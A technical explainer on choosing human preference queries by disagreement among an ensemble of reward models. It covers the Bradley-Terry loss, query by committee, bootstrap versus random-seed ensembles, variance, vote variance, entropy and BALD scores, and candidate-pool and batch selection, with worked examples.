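# Choosing human preference queries by disagreement among reward models, and what the ensemble costs

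## Learning a reward from human comparisons, and why the choice of question matters

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. A reward function scores the agent's actions, and a learning algorithm adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to raise the scores. A reward function for chess is easy to write because the game has a winner, but nobody knows how to write one for scrambling an egg or answering a medical question tactfully. Preference-based reinforcement learning instead asks people which of two examples of behaviour is better. From many such answers, a neural network called the reward model learns to score behaviour that no person has looked at. Developers of large language models use the same approach, asking people to compare two responses to the same prompt.

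Each comparison takes a person's time, so it matters which pairs people see. The default is random selection, which draws pairs uniformly from those available. Disagreement sampling uses an ensemble of several reward models for the same task and picks the pairs on which their predictions differ most. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought the method into deep learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they also reported that it worsened performance on some tasks.

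### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues worked with simulated robots and Atari games, and hid the true reward function from the agent. Their system runs three processes in parallel. In the first, the policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to maximize predicted reward. The second process cuts short clips, called segments, from the resulting record of observations and actions and shows them to a person in pairs, called queries. The person picks the better segment, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the system discards the query. The third process fits the reward model to all the answers so far and passes the updated model to the first.

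Collecting comparisons and retraining the reward model has to continue throughout training, because an improving policy behaves in ways that no one has yet judged. When the researchers collected all their labels at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally indefinitely. A question that is useful at the start of training may therefore be useless an hour later, or the reverse.

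The usual pipeline for language models has more distinct stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes how developers take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. They fit this reward model to people's choices between responses, then train the policy on its scores, with a penalty if the policy drifts too far from where it started. In this setting, a segment is one whole response.

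### How a choice becomes a score

Between the person's answer and the reward model stands a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Write R(A) for the reward model's total score for segment A, summed over its time steps. The predicted probability that the person prefers A to B is

P(A ≻ B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

Chess ratings work in a similar way, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. Because only the gap matters, scores of 2 and 1 give the same prediction as scores of 102 and 101. Comparisons therefore can't determine the absolute level of a reward, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled the model's output before the agent used it.

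Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what the person actually said:

loss = − Σ [ μ(A) log P(A ≻ B) + μ(B) log P(B ≻ A) ]

The sum runs over all labelled queries. The label μ puts weight 1 on the segment the person chose, or 1/2 on each segment if they tie.

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The model then predicts that the person will pick A with probability 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks A, 1.31 if they pick B, and 0.81 if they call it a tie. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap R(A) − R(B) is more informative, because it measures how strongly each answer pushes on the scores. Its size equals the probability the model gave to the other answer, so it is 0.27 for the expected choice of A and 0.73 for the surprising choice of B. If the gap were 5 instead of 1, the slope for a choice of A would be less than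 0.01 in size, even though the person would spend the same few seconds answering.

On its own, the formula makes too little allowance for human error. At a gap of 10, it gives the "wrong" answer a probability of one in 22,000, so a single mistaken answer adds 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that labellers answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the probability of either answer at 5% or more and caps the loss from one query at about 3.

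### Scarce labels, and pairs that teach little

The 2017 experiments used clips of 1 to 2 seconds, and contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to answer the average query. Each robotics task got 700 human labels, or 35 minutes to an hour of work, and each Atari game got 5,500. An Atari agent trained for 50 million time steps. With clips of 25 steps, 5,500 pairs cover at most about half of one per cent of that experience, and the reward model alone scored the rest.

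A plain choice between two clips also carries at most one bit of information, and many randomly drawn pairs carry far less. Some pairs are so easy that a half-trained reward model already predicts the answer, such as when one clip shows a robot running and the other shows it lying on its back. Liu and colleagues express this using Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation narrows down a model's parameters. For a reward that is linear in some features of the response, the information in a query is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one answer, multiplied by a term that grows with the difference between the two items' features. The first factor falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so it takes about 25 queries at p = 0.99 to match one evenly balanced query with the same difference in features.

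Other pairs fail on the second factor, because the two clips are nearly the same. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, ran into this in 2012 with Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. Many different policies there produce almost identical driving, so random queries tended to show trajectories that were hard to tell apart, and later queries resembled earlier ones. More than 500 random queries were needed to match what the learner achieved with 50 chosen ones. (A program with a known target policy gave the answers, not a person.)

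That tenfold saving did not carry over to every problem in the same paper. In Acrobot, a swinging two-link robot, random queries found the target policy after only 25 questions, which left almost no room for improvement. On a bicycle-balancing task, the researchers started every query near an upright position, where good riding is not rare and looks very different from bad riding, and chosen queries again did only slightly better than random ones. Selection helps when only a small minority of the available pairs are informative, because random queries do nearly as well when most pairs are.

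### Query by committee

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples a person labels. Disagreement sampling descends from one of the older active learning methods, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in *Query by Committee* (1992). The method trains a committee of learners on the same data, then asks for a label on the input that splits the committee most evenly.

Their first illustration was the children's game of high-low. A teacher hides a number between 0 and 1, and the learner guesses numbers and is told "higher" or "lower". If the learner guesses at random, it can soon predict most of the answers. Once the hidden number is known to lie in an interval a tenth of the range, nine random guesses in ten fall outside that interval and reveal nothing new. Ten random guesses leave an interval that is a sixth of the range on average, while ten guesses at the midpoint of the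 remaining interval leave less than a thousandth. A committee approximates the midpoint strategy without computing the midpoint. Each member is a random guess consistent with the answers so far, so a question that splits a large committee in half also splits the remaining possibilities roughly in half.

The high-low problem doesn't really need a committee, but the method still works when the set of remaining possibilities has a shape that nobody can compute. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, analysed a version with two members. The algorithm draws an unlabelled example at random and picks two hypotheses at random from all those that fit the labels so far. If they predict the same label, it discards the example. If they differ, it asks for the label. They proved that the error falls exponentially with the number of questions,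 as long as the expected information per question stays above some fixed minimum. Cutting the error by a factor of ten then takes a fixed number of extra labels, whereas in the high-low problem a learner with random examples needs ten times as many labels in total.

The same paper shows that gaining information does not always reduce a learner's error. Suppose a learner is tested on two separate games of high-low but asks only about the first. It can gain a full bit from every question and never improve at the second game, so its error stops falling. Query by committee avoids this problem because it filters examples drawn at random from the test distribution, and two random hypotheses disagree most often in the game where more remains unknown. A learner free to construct any question would not have this protection.

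Freund and colleagues assumed labels without noise, but human preferences are noisy. The exponential advantage also applies only in the long run. When Seung and colleagues applied a two-member committee to a perceptron (a simple one-layer classifier), its error stayed very close to the error from training on random examples for as long as labels were few relative to the number of weights. The 2017 robotics reward model had over 4,000 weights between its two 64-unit layers alone, and 700 labels to train them. The perceptron result does not transfer directly to such a network, but it is a reason not to expect the textbook gains from the first few hundred questions.

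### Two kinds of uncertainty

Noise matters because a reward model can be unsure for two quite different reasons, and only one of them is a reason to ask.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data. Suppose a labeller wants a one-legged robot to do backflips but has so far compared only clips of it toppling over. The next clip shows the robot leaving the ground and starting to rotate. The labeller can tell at once that this is better, but the reward model's score is close to a guess because none of the earlier labels cover anything similar. A few labels on clips like this one are enough to resolve the uncertainty.

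Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the answers themselves. If a hundred people compare two clips of a robot running at nearly the same speed and may not call a tie, about fifty will pick each. More labels reduce uncertainty about whether the split is even, but they don't make the next answer more predictable. Confusing clips have a similar effect. On the game Qbert, the 2017 agent failed to get past the first level with human labels, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game were hard to judge.

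A single reward model may predict 0.5 because the comparison is a toss-up or because the model hasn't learned which option people prefer. Choosing the comparisons with predictions closest to 0.5 would use labels on both kinds. An ensemble can partly separate them. If all the members predict 0.5, they agree that the comparison is a toss-up. If half predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but the members have learned different things, and a label would be evidence against one of the two groups.

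In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) had already used the distinction in a robot that learned to grasp objects from numerical ratings instead of comparisons. Their system modelled the reward as a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance with every prediction. The variance is small near outcomes that a person has already rated and grows with distance from them. The system also estimated the noise in the ratings, and it requested a new rating only if the standard deviation of its prediction, divided by that of the noise, exceeded a set threshold.

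### Why deep learning turned to an ensemble

Most of the ideas behind disagreement sampling therefore existed before 2017. The earlier systems all used models small enough to reason about. Daniel and colleagues gave their Gaussian process a few features of each outcome, which they assumed a designer would supply. Wilson and colleagues used policies with between 12 and 100 parameters and drew samples from the posterior, the probability distribution over parameter settings given the answers so far. In one of their two selection methods, they drew two policies from the posterior and asked about starting states from which the two would behave very differently. Robotics researchers have continued to use Gaussian processes. For example, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) combined them with actively chosen preference queries.

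*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) came closest to the 2017 loop. Its agent showed an expert one new demonstration at a time, and the expert said whether it was better than the best one so far. A demonstration's utility was a weighted sum of the shares of time the robot spent in each of a set of automatically discovered states. On Mountain Car and a simulated cancer-treatment problem, about 15 rankings were enough to match a method that learned from an expert demonstration, though here too a program acted as the expert.

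These methods do not work for Atari screens. The 2017 reward model for those games took four stacked images of 84 by 84 pixels, over 28,000 numbers, and passed them through several layers of a neural network. There was no short list of features to weight and no practical way to sample from an exact posterior over all the network's weights. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained three networks and used the variance of their predictions as a stand-in for uncertainty. This was easy to program and worked with any network, but they called it "a crude approximation". Query by committee assumes that members are drawn at random from all the models that fit the data, and training three networks with the same procedure does not guarantee such a draw.

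The ideal they named instead was the expected value of information, which asks how much better the agent's final behaviour would be, on average, if it knew the answer to a query. With U(π) for the true worth of a policy π, the value of a query q with possible answers y is

EVOI(q) = Σ P(y | q) · max E[U(π) | q, y] − max E[U(π)]

where the sum runs over the answers and each maximum over the available policies. The first term is the expected worth of the best policy chosen after hearing the answer, and the second is the expected worth of the best policy chosen now.

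Suppose two reward functions are equally plausible. Under the first, running is worth 10 and hopping 4; under the second, running is worth 0 and hopping 6. Without more information, either policy has an expected value of 5. A query that reveals the right reward function lets the agent run in the first case and hop in the second, for an average of 8, so the query is worth 3. A query about which of two ways of falling over is worse may split the ensemble just as evenly, in which case disagreement sampling cannot distinguish it from the first query. But this second query is worth nothing if the agent intends to do neither and the answer gives no information about running or hopping.

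The maximum inside the sum is hard to compute. An exact calculation for one candidate query requires updating the reward model and finding the best policy for each possible answer, and an Atari training run took about a day. Akrour and colleagues had already found a closely related quantity intractable for their linear utilities and used an approximation instead. The approximation did well in an artificial test with up to 100 dimensions, but random selection caught up as the number of dimensions grew. Wilson and colleagues tried a simpler look-ahead rule, which measures how far an answer would shift the learner's beliefs but ignores the value of that shift. Even this rule ran about ten times slower than their disagreement rule, for a slight advantage on three of four problems.

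Christiano and colleagues left choosing queries by their value of information to future work. In 2026, Liu and colleagues listed three common acquisition functions (rules for scoring candidate queries): the variance of the predicted reward difference, the entropy of the predicted answer, and the expected information gain. All three measure how much there is to learn from a query, but not how much learning it would improve the agent's behavior.

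## Building the ensemble and measuring disagreement

Reward models that started with the same weights and were trained on the same labels in the same order would never disagree, so the designer of an ensemble has to introduce differences deliberately.

### Training the members

Every member has the same architecture but starts from its own random weights. Each also gets its own version of the labels, through a standard statistical technique called the bootstrap. If people have answered 700 queries, each member trains on 700 random draws from those answers, with replacement. Some answers turn up two or more times and others not at all. The chance that a given answer never turns up is

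(1 − 1/700)^700 ≈ 0.368 ≈ 1/e

so each member trains on about 443 different answers and misses the other 257.

The answers a member did not train on serve as its validation set. The 2017 system adjusted a penalty on large weights to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio suggests that the member is memorising individual answers and needs a stronger penalty, while a lower one suggests that the penalty is too strong. A very strong penalty also reduces disagreement, because it flattens every member's scores and moves all their predictions toward 0.5.

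The members miss different answers, so most answers are used to train at least one of them. Each member has a 0.368 chance of missing a given answer, so the chance that all three members of the 2017 system miss it is 0.368 cubed, or about 5%, which is about 35 of the 700 answers.

After training, the agent needs a single reward. The system shifts and rescales each member's scores to the same mean and standard deviation, then averages them. Without this normalisation, the member with the widest range of scores would dominate the average. Suppose one member scores three clips at 1, 2 and 3, while another scores them at 110, 100 and 90. The raw averages are 55.5, 51 and 46.5, which follow the second member's ranking. After normalisation, the two opposite rankings cancel and all three clips get the same average reward.

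Choosing queries requires the members' separate predictions rather than their average. The Bradley-Terry formula converts each member's scores for a pair of clips into a probability that a person will prefer one clip to the other. Adding a constant to all of a member's scores leaves this probability unchanged, but rescaling them changes it. A gap of 2 between the clips' scores gives a probability of 0.88, and halving the scores reduces it to 0.73. Christiano and colleagues describe normalisation only as part of the averaging, so anyone rebuilding the system has to decide whether to measure disagreement before or after rescaling.

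### Whether to resample the labels

The bootstrap leaves more than a third of the labels out of each member's training data, which matters because labels are scarce. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, found that the bootstrap made their networks perform worse. They instead trained every member on the full dataset and got good results with only random starting weights and a random order of examples. *Deeply Uncertain* (2020) reports no improvement from adding the bootstrap to random starts. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) notes that a bootstrapped ensemble can do worse than a single network trained on all the data.

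Two later studies of reward models dropped the bootstrap as well. Clarke (2019), in *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, trained five networks from different random weights, each on its own random sequence of small batches. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that different random seeds alone produced a diverse set of reward functions. Other fields use the same method. For example, *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification* (2026), which covers separating real astronomical detections from false ones, measures disagreement as the standard deviation of the probabilities from networks that differ only in their random weights and training.

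However, the labels are themselves a random sample, and a different 700 comparisons would have produced a somewhat different reward model. Disagreement among members that all train on the same labels cannot reflect this source of uncertainty. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) addresses this with a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new target values from a fitted model so every member keeps all the inputs. In experiments on predicting numerical values, the method improved significantly on ordinary deep ensembles.

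All of this evidence except the two reward-model studies comes from standard prediction problems, and neither of those two studies reports a direct test of the bootstrap. With only a few hundred comparisons, losing a third of the labels hurts more, and the result depends more on which comparisons are in the sample.

### Where the members agree

Members agree near the labelled data because the training loss penalises any member that contradicts the labels. Far from the data, the loss barely constrains the scores, so they depend on each member's initial weights and how training changed them.

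Suppose people have compared clips of a robot moving at speeds between 0 and 2 metres per second and have always chosen the faster clip. All three ensemble members fit these labels equally well by scoring faster clips higher. The agent then learns to run at 6 metres per second. Above 2, where there are no labels, one member's scores may keep rising with speed, another's may level off, and the third's may fall. For a clip at 6 against a clip at 3, the members might predict reward gaps of +3, 0 and −2, which give probabilities of 0.95, 0.50 and 0.12 that a person prefers the faster clip. Whichever clip the person chose, the answer would count strongly against at least one member's predictions.

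Unfamiliar behaviour doesn't always produce disagreement, though. If the robot was upright in every fast clip and lying down in every slow one, all three members might learn to reward only being upright. They would then all give a low reward to a robot sliding quickly on its side, even if the labeller cares only about speed. Because the members share an architecture and a set of labels, they can all make the same mistake, and disagreement sampling is unlikely to find it.

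### A stand-in for a posterior

The spread of predictions would measure epistemic uncertainty if the networks were sampled from the true posterior over weights. But an ensemble contains only a few weight settings that training happened to reach. Each lies near a best fit, so the ensemble omits the many settings in the posterior that fit slightly less well. It also counts its members equally, even if the region around one holds far more of the posterior probability than the regions around the others.

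The difference is clearest in a model with only one best fit. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few features and training penalises large weights, the loss has a single minimum, which training reaches from any starting point. A hundred members with different random starts and the same labels would then give identical predictions. They would agree after five labels as completely as after five thousand, even though the posterior after five labels is very wide. Only resampled labels would separate them. Deep networks have many minima, so random starts do produce a spread, but this spread measures how much the outcome of training varies, which need not match how much the labels leave undetermined. (Members fine-tuned from one pretrained language model start with most of their weights in common, so they have fewer initial differences to build on.)

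Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Clarke states that a deep ensemble does not perform a Bayesian approximation, but notes that it has given good uncertainty estimates in experiments. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) is more favourable, stating that random starts sample diverse regions of weight space and that averaging the members implicitly approximates a Bayesian average.

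*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) offers the most specific defence of deep ensembles. It splits an estimate of epistemic uncertainty into one part from the randomness of training and another from the sampling of the data. In its experiments, the training part was larger and ordinary deep ensembles tracked it closely, which the paper concludes is why they work. However, its theoretical result holds in the limit of large datasets, so it is weaker support for using ensembles when a reward model has only 700 labels.

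### Four ways to score a query

Once each member has made a prediction, a formula combines the predictions into one number per query. Below, p₁ to p_K are the K members' probabilities that the person prefers clip A to clip B, and p̄ is their average.

The variance of the predicted probabilities is

V = (1/K) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

It is zero when all the members give the same probability, whatever that probability is. The standard deviation, which Clarke used, ranks queries in the same order.

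Vote variance considers only which clip each member favours. If a share v of the members puts the probability above 0.5, the score is

v(1 − v)

Christiano and colleagues wrote that each member predicts which segment the person will prefer, and the system selects the pairs for which these predictions have the highest variance. This description fits either formula. Clarke interpreted it as the spread of probabilities, while Shin and colleagues interpreted it as the variance of votes. Two teams can therefore choose different queries while both claiming to use the 2017 method.

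The entropy of the average prediction measures how unpredictable the answer is, in bits:

H(p̄) = −p̄ log₂ p̄ − (1 − p̄) log₂(1 − p̄)

The entropy of the mean preference probability p̄ is highest, at 1 bit, when p̄ = 0.5, and falls to 0 when p̄ is 0 or 1. It can also be computed from a single reward model, because it depends on only one probability.

The last score is mutual information, which measures how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) named it BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. Computing it directly requires a new posterior for every candidate query and every possible answer. Christiano and colleagues drew ten candidate pairs for every one they used, so choosing 700 queries this way, with two possible answers each,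 would take 14,000 posterior updates.

Mutual information is symmetric, however. The amount that the answer reveals about the parameters equals the amount that the parameters would reveal about the answer, and the latter requires only predictions. For an ensemble it is

I = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(pᵢ)

H(p̄) is the total uncertainty about the answer. The average of the H(pᵢ) is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if we knew which member was right, so it represents noise in the answer. Subtracting it from H(p̄) leaves the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between members.

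### Three pairs, four scores

The table applies the formulas to three members and three candidate queries.

| Members' predictions | Average | Variance | Vote variance | Entropy (bits) | BALD (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.90, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.600 | 0.127 | 0.222 | 0.971 | 0.418 |
| 0.99, 0.95, 0.60 | 0.847 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.618 | 0.172 |

For the pair with predictions of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.10, the average prediction is 0.6. The deviations from it are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.5, whose squares sum to 0.38, and dividing by 3 gives a variance of 0.127. Two of the three members favour clip A, so the vote variance is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, or 0.222. The entropy of the average prediction is 0.971 bits. The members' own entropies are 0.469, 0.722 and 0.469 bits, which average 0.553, so the BALD score is 0.971 − 0.553 = 0.418 bits.

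Entropy gives its highest score to the pair on which all three members predict 0.5, while variance and BALD both give it zero. Because of this, choosing by entropy performed poorly when Houlsby and colleagues tested it on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points at the boundary between two classes. On many real datasets, entropy did as well as BALD, which they took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. Human preferences are noisy, so the choice between entropy and BALD should matter more for reward models.

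Vote variance is zero for the pair with predictions of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60, because all three members favour clip A. But the first member assigns a 1% probability to the person choosing clip B, while the third assigns 40%. The variance of the predictions and BALD both capture this difference.

Vote variance can also overstate disagreement. Predictions of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.49 get a vote variance of 0.222, the same as 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, although the ordinary variance of the first set is only 0.00009. The zero for the toss-up pair in the table depends on how ties are counted. A real network almost never outputs exactly 0.5, and slight variation around 0.5 would raise the vote variance to its maximum. Houlsby and colleagues made the same criticism of query by committee, that counting votes discards each member's confidence and so can waste questions on noisy cases, as entropy does.

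### Variance or mutual information

Variance and BALD agree on the order of the three pairs in the table, but they do not always agree. When the members' predictions are fairly close together, BALD is approximately

I ≈ 0.72 × V / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

The denominator is the variance of the answer, with A counted as 1 and B as 0. BALD therefore measures disagreement relative to how unpredictable the answer is, which gives extra weight to disagreement about probabilities near 0 or 1.

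Suppose the members predict 0.35, 0.50 and 0.65 for a balanced query and 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80 for a lopsided one. Variance sampling picks the balanced query, whose variance is 0.015 compared with 0.007 for the lopsided one. BALD picks the lopsided query, which scores 0.062 bits compared with 0.044 for the balanced one. The answer to a lopsided query contains little noise, so a surprising answer is strong evidence.

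That reasoning assumes that people rarely make mistakes on easy questions. If the model allows for random answers 10% of the time, as the 2017 system did, a prediction of 0.99 becomes 0.941. BALD then gives the balanced query 0.035 bits and the lopsided one 0.034, which reverses their ranking. Variance sampling still ranks queries in the same order, because the correction multiplies every variance by 0.81. BALD therefore needs a realistic error rate in the model when humans label the queries, while variance sampling is much less sensitive to that rate.

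Ober, Diethe and colleagues (2025), in *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities*, argue for using the spread of probabilities because it is purely epistemic: more data could eliminate all uncertainty about a probability. Mutual information also depends on the noisy answers, so it can reflect noise as well as ignorance. For a single question with two possible answers, their score ranks queries in the same order as variance. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, their score did marginally better than BALD when the learner chose one label at a time. Five runs on an image classifier aren't enough to show that the same holds for preferences, but they suggest that using the simpler score sacrifices little performance.

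### What the scores leave out

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) point out in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* that BALD does not account for which inputs the model will face later, so it can favour data of little relevance. Their alternative measures the information gained about predictions on those later inputs. But a reward model's inputs change as the policy improves, so a designer would first have to guess what the agent will do next.

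Clarke raised another problem, which is specific to comparisons. A disagreement score computed from one pair's predictions cannot account for the links between pairs. Suppose a person has already preferred clip A to clip B. If they now prefer B to C, the model can also infer that they prefer A to C, so one label provides two facts. If they prefer C to B, the order of A and C remains open. A question about two unrelated clips, D and E, doesn't allow a second inference of this kind, yet it may have the higher disagreement score.

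### How noisy the score is with few members

If the designer trained three new members from other random starts, the same query would get a different score. Ideally, the selection step would use the variance across every member that the training procedure could produce, but three members are a very small sample of these.

Standard statistics gives the size of the error if the members' predictions follow a normal distribution. Let s² be the sample variance, with K − 1 in the denominator, and σ² the true variance. Then (K − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with mean K − 1 and variance 2(K − 1). Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives

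relative error = √(2/(K − 1))

This is 100% for three members, 71% for five and 47% for ten. Reducing it to 10% would take 201 members. (Dividing by K instead, as in the formula for V, shrinks every score by the same factor and leaves the relative error unchanged.)

With three members, the sample variance follows an exponential distribution. About one query in ten gets an estimate below a tenth of its true variance, and about one in twenty gets an estimate above three times its true variance. If one query has four times the true variance of another, the one with the lower variance still gets the higher score 20% of the time.

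Real probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and often bunch near the ends, so the normal formula is only a guide. Vote variance shows how much the error can depend on the shape of the distribution. With three members, the vote is either unanimous or two to one, so the score can only be 0 or 2/9. If half of all possible members would favour clip A and half clip B, three random members are still unanimous a quarter of the time, and the query then scores zero. If only one in ten possible members dissents, the vote splits 27% of the time, and the query then scores 2/9, as high as an evenly divided query can score. The relative error is 58% for the evenly divided query and 164% for the one with rare dissent. Ties also become common, and if more queries score 2/9 than the labeller has time for, the choice between them must be made on some other basis.

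Adding members reduces only this sampling error. A hundred members with the same blind spot would give a very precise estimate of their agreement but still be wrong.

### Taking the highest of many noisy scores

Disagreement sampling keeps only the highest-scoring queries, so it favours those whose scores happen to be too high. Suppose every candidate has the same true variance, the ensemble has three members, and the system selects the top tenth of candidates. Under the normal approximation, the selected queries' average score is 3.3 times the true variance. With ten members, it is still about twice the true variance. High scores on the selected queries are therefore poor evidence that the reward model is very uncertain about them, and a rule that ends querying once the top score falls below a threshold would end it too late.

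Selection can still help when the candidates differ. Suppose 5% of them are highly uncertain, with four times the variance of the others, and the system again keeps the top tenth. If it selected at random, 5% of the set would be highly uncertain queries. With perfect scores, it would select all the highly uncertain queries, and they would make up half of the set. The next table shows the results for noisy scores, again under the normal approximation.

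| Members | Relative error of the variance | Chance that a query with a quarter of the variance scores higher | Highly uncertain share of the chosen queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 20% | 26% |
| 5 | 71% | 10% | 35% |
| 10 | 47% | 2.5% | 45% |

With a three-member ensemble, highly uncertain queries appear among the selected queries at about five times the rate of random selection, which supports using a small ensemble. However, roughly three-quarters of the selected queries are ordinary ones whose measured disagreement was high by chance.

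Noise in the disagreement scores does little harm if it is spread evenly over the candidates, because the queries are then effectively chosen at random. Noise that consistently favours certain kinds of clip is more dangerous. Clarke suggested that disagreement scores may be biased in this way early in training, when the ensemble members have seen few labels. If their outputs are erratic on clips with unusual body positions, for example, those clips will keep getting high scores whether or not their labels are useful. Random selection has no such bias, so it can do better than a poor disagreement score. Houlsby and colleagues also noticed that BALD sometimes did badly on the first few data points, and recommended choosing those at random.

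Shin and colleagues tested ensembles of three, seven and fourteen members on a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, learning from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. A program that knew the true reward answered the queries. With vote variance, the final policy scored 1,025 with three members, 1,116 with seven and 1,100 with fourteen. With mutual information, the scores were 1,089, 1,092 and 1,129. The larger gain from three to seven members under vote variance is consistent with the number of possible vote-variance scores rising from two to four. Mutual information can already take a continuous range of values with three members.

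However, the experiment is weak evidence because each result comes from only three runs. On the same Hopper data, Shin and colleagues also trained an agent with a constant reward that carried no information about the task, and it scored 1,193, higher than any agent trained with an ensemble.

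## From scores to questions: the candidate pool and the batch

A disagreement score ranks queries, but the designer still has to decide which queries to score and how many of the top ones to send to the labeller. Disagreement sampling usually runs as a loop:

1. The policy acts, and the system saves its recent behaviour.
2. The system cuts this behaviour into segments and pairs them at random. These pairs form the candidate pool.
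3. Every ensemble member predicts the labeller's choice for every pair in the pool.
4. The system computes each pair's disagreement score and keeps the highest-scoring few as the batch.
5. The labeller answers the queries in the batch, and the system adds the answers to its labels.
6. The system retrains every member on all the labels and returns to step 1.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues drew ten candidates for every query they asked. They asked less often as training went on, at a rate inversely proportional to the time steps elapsed, so they asked about as many queries between 1 million and 2 million steps as between 2 million and 4 million. The first batch is a special case, because before any labels arrive the reward models differ only in their random starting weights. PEBBLE, a widely used system from 2021, picks its first batch at random.

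### Why the pool is only a sample

A set of n clips contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about n²/2. A thousand clips give 499,500 pairs. An Atari run of 50 million time steps, cut into 25-step clips, gives 2 million clips and about 2 trillion pairs. Each ensemble member needs to score each clip only once and can then predict the preference for any pair with little more than a subtraction, so ranking every pair among a thousand clips is easy. With 2 million clips, the difficulty is going through all the pairs.

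Scoring every pair would also make the top of the list repetitive. If the ensemble members score one odd clip very differently, all 999 pairs that contain it may rank near the top. With random pools of 50 pairs, that clip appears on average once in every ten pools.

The price of sampling is that rare pairs may never enter the pool. Suppose 1 pair in 1,000 is informative, and the system draws 50 pairs to choose 5. The chance that the pool contains at least one informative pair is

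1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

so about 95 batches in 100 contain no informative pair, however good the disagreement score is. Picking 5 pairs at random does worse still, with a chance of 0.5%. For an even chance of catching one, the pool would need 693 pairs, and for a 95% chance it would need 2,995.

The odds look better over a whole run. With 700 queries and ten candidates for each, the pool contains about seven informative pairs, while 700 random queries would include 0.7 on average. The ratio of candidates to queries limits the gain, so here a type of pair can be at most ten times as common in the batch as in the pool.

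Pairs in which both clips show something unusual are especially rare. If 1 clip in 100 shows an attempted backflip, about 2% of random pairs contain at least one attempt, but only 0.01% contain two. The reward model will soon learn from pairs with one attempt that attempts are good. To learn which attempts are better, it needs pairs with two, and a pool of 50 random pairs has only a 0.5% chance of containing such a pair.

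A bigger pool contains more rare pairs, but also more pairs that score high by chance. With three ensemble members and the normal approximation, the highest score among 10 equally uncertain pairs averages 2.9 times their true variance, and among 1,000 such pairs it averages 7.5 times. Scoring the extra candidates also takes computation, which matters most when the reward models are large.

### Near-duplicates in a batch

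The scores are most accurate when the system retrains after every answer, but then the labeller has to wait for each retraining. Systems therefore choose queries in batches (Clarke tested the effect of batch size). Filling a batch with the highest-scoring pairs works badly if those pairs resemble each other. An agent that has just learned to hop backwards will produce dozens of clips of nearly the same hop. Every pair of a hop and a walk may score high, although the first answer provides most of the information the others would.

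In *BatchBALD*, Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) tested batch selection on a pool full of near-duplicates. They took MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, added two copies of every training image, and put slight noise on all of them. A learner that took the ten images with the highest BALD scores at each step did worse than one that picked images at random.

Their remedy scores the batch as a whole. Instead of adding up the information from separate answers, it computes the information that all the answers together would give about the model:

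I(y₁, …, y_b; ω) = H(y₁, …, y_b) − Σ E[H(yᵢ | ω)]

Here ω stands for the model's parameters. For an ensemble, it identifies the correct member. The first term is the joint entropy of all b answers, so it counts overlapping information only once.

The earlier query, with predictions of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.10, has a BALD score of 0.418 bits, and a near-copy of it gets the same score. A third query, with predictions of 0.90, 0.10 and 0.50, scores 0.354 bits. Ranking by separate scores therefore fills a batch of two with the first query and its copy. But once the first query is in the batch, the copy adds 0.210 bits, while the third query adds 0.352 because it separates the first two members, which the first query barely does. The copy adds information only because answers are noisy, so a second answer partly checks the first. If the labeller repeats the earlier answer out of habit, the copy adds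 less.

Finding the best batch would mean checking every combination of candidates. Kirsch and colleagues instead add one query at a time, always the one that raises the joint score most. They prove that this reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best joint score. On the ordinary digits, their method needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 250 when candidates were scored separately.

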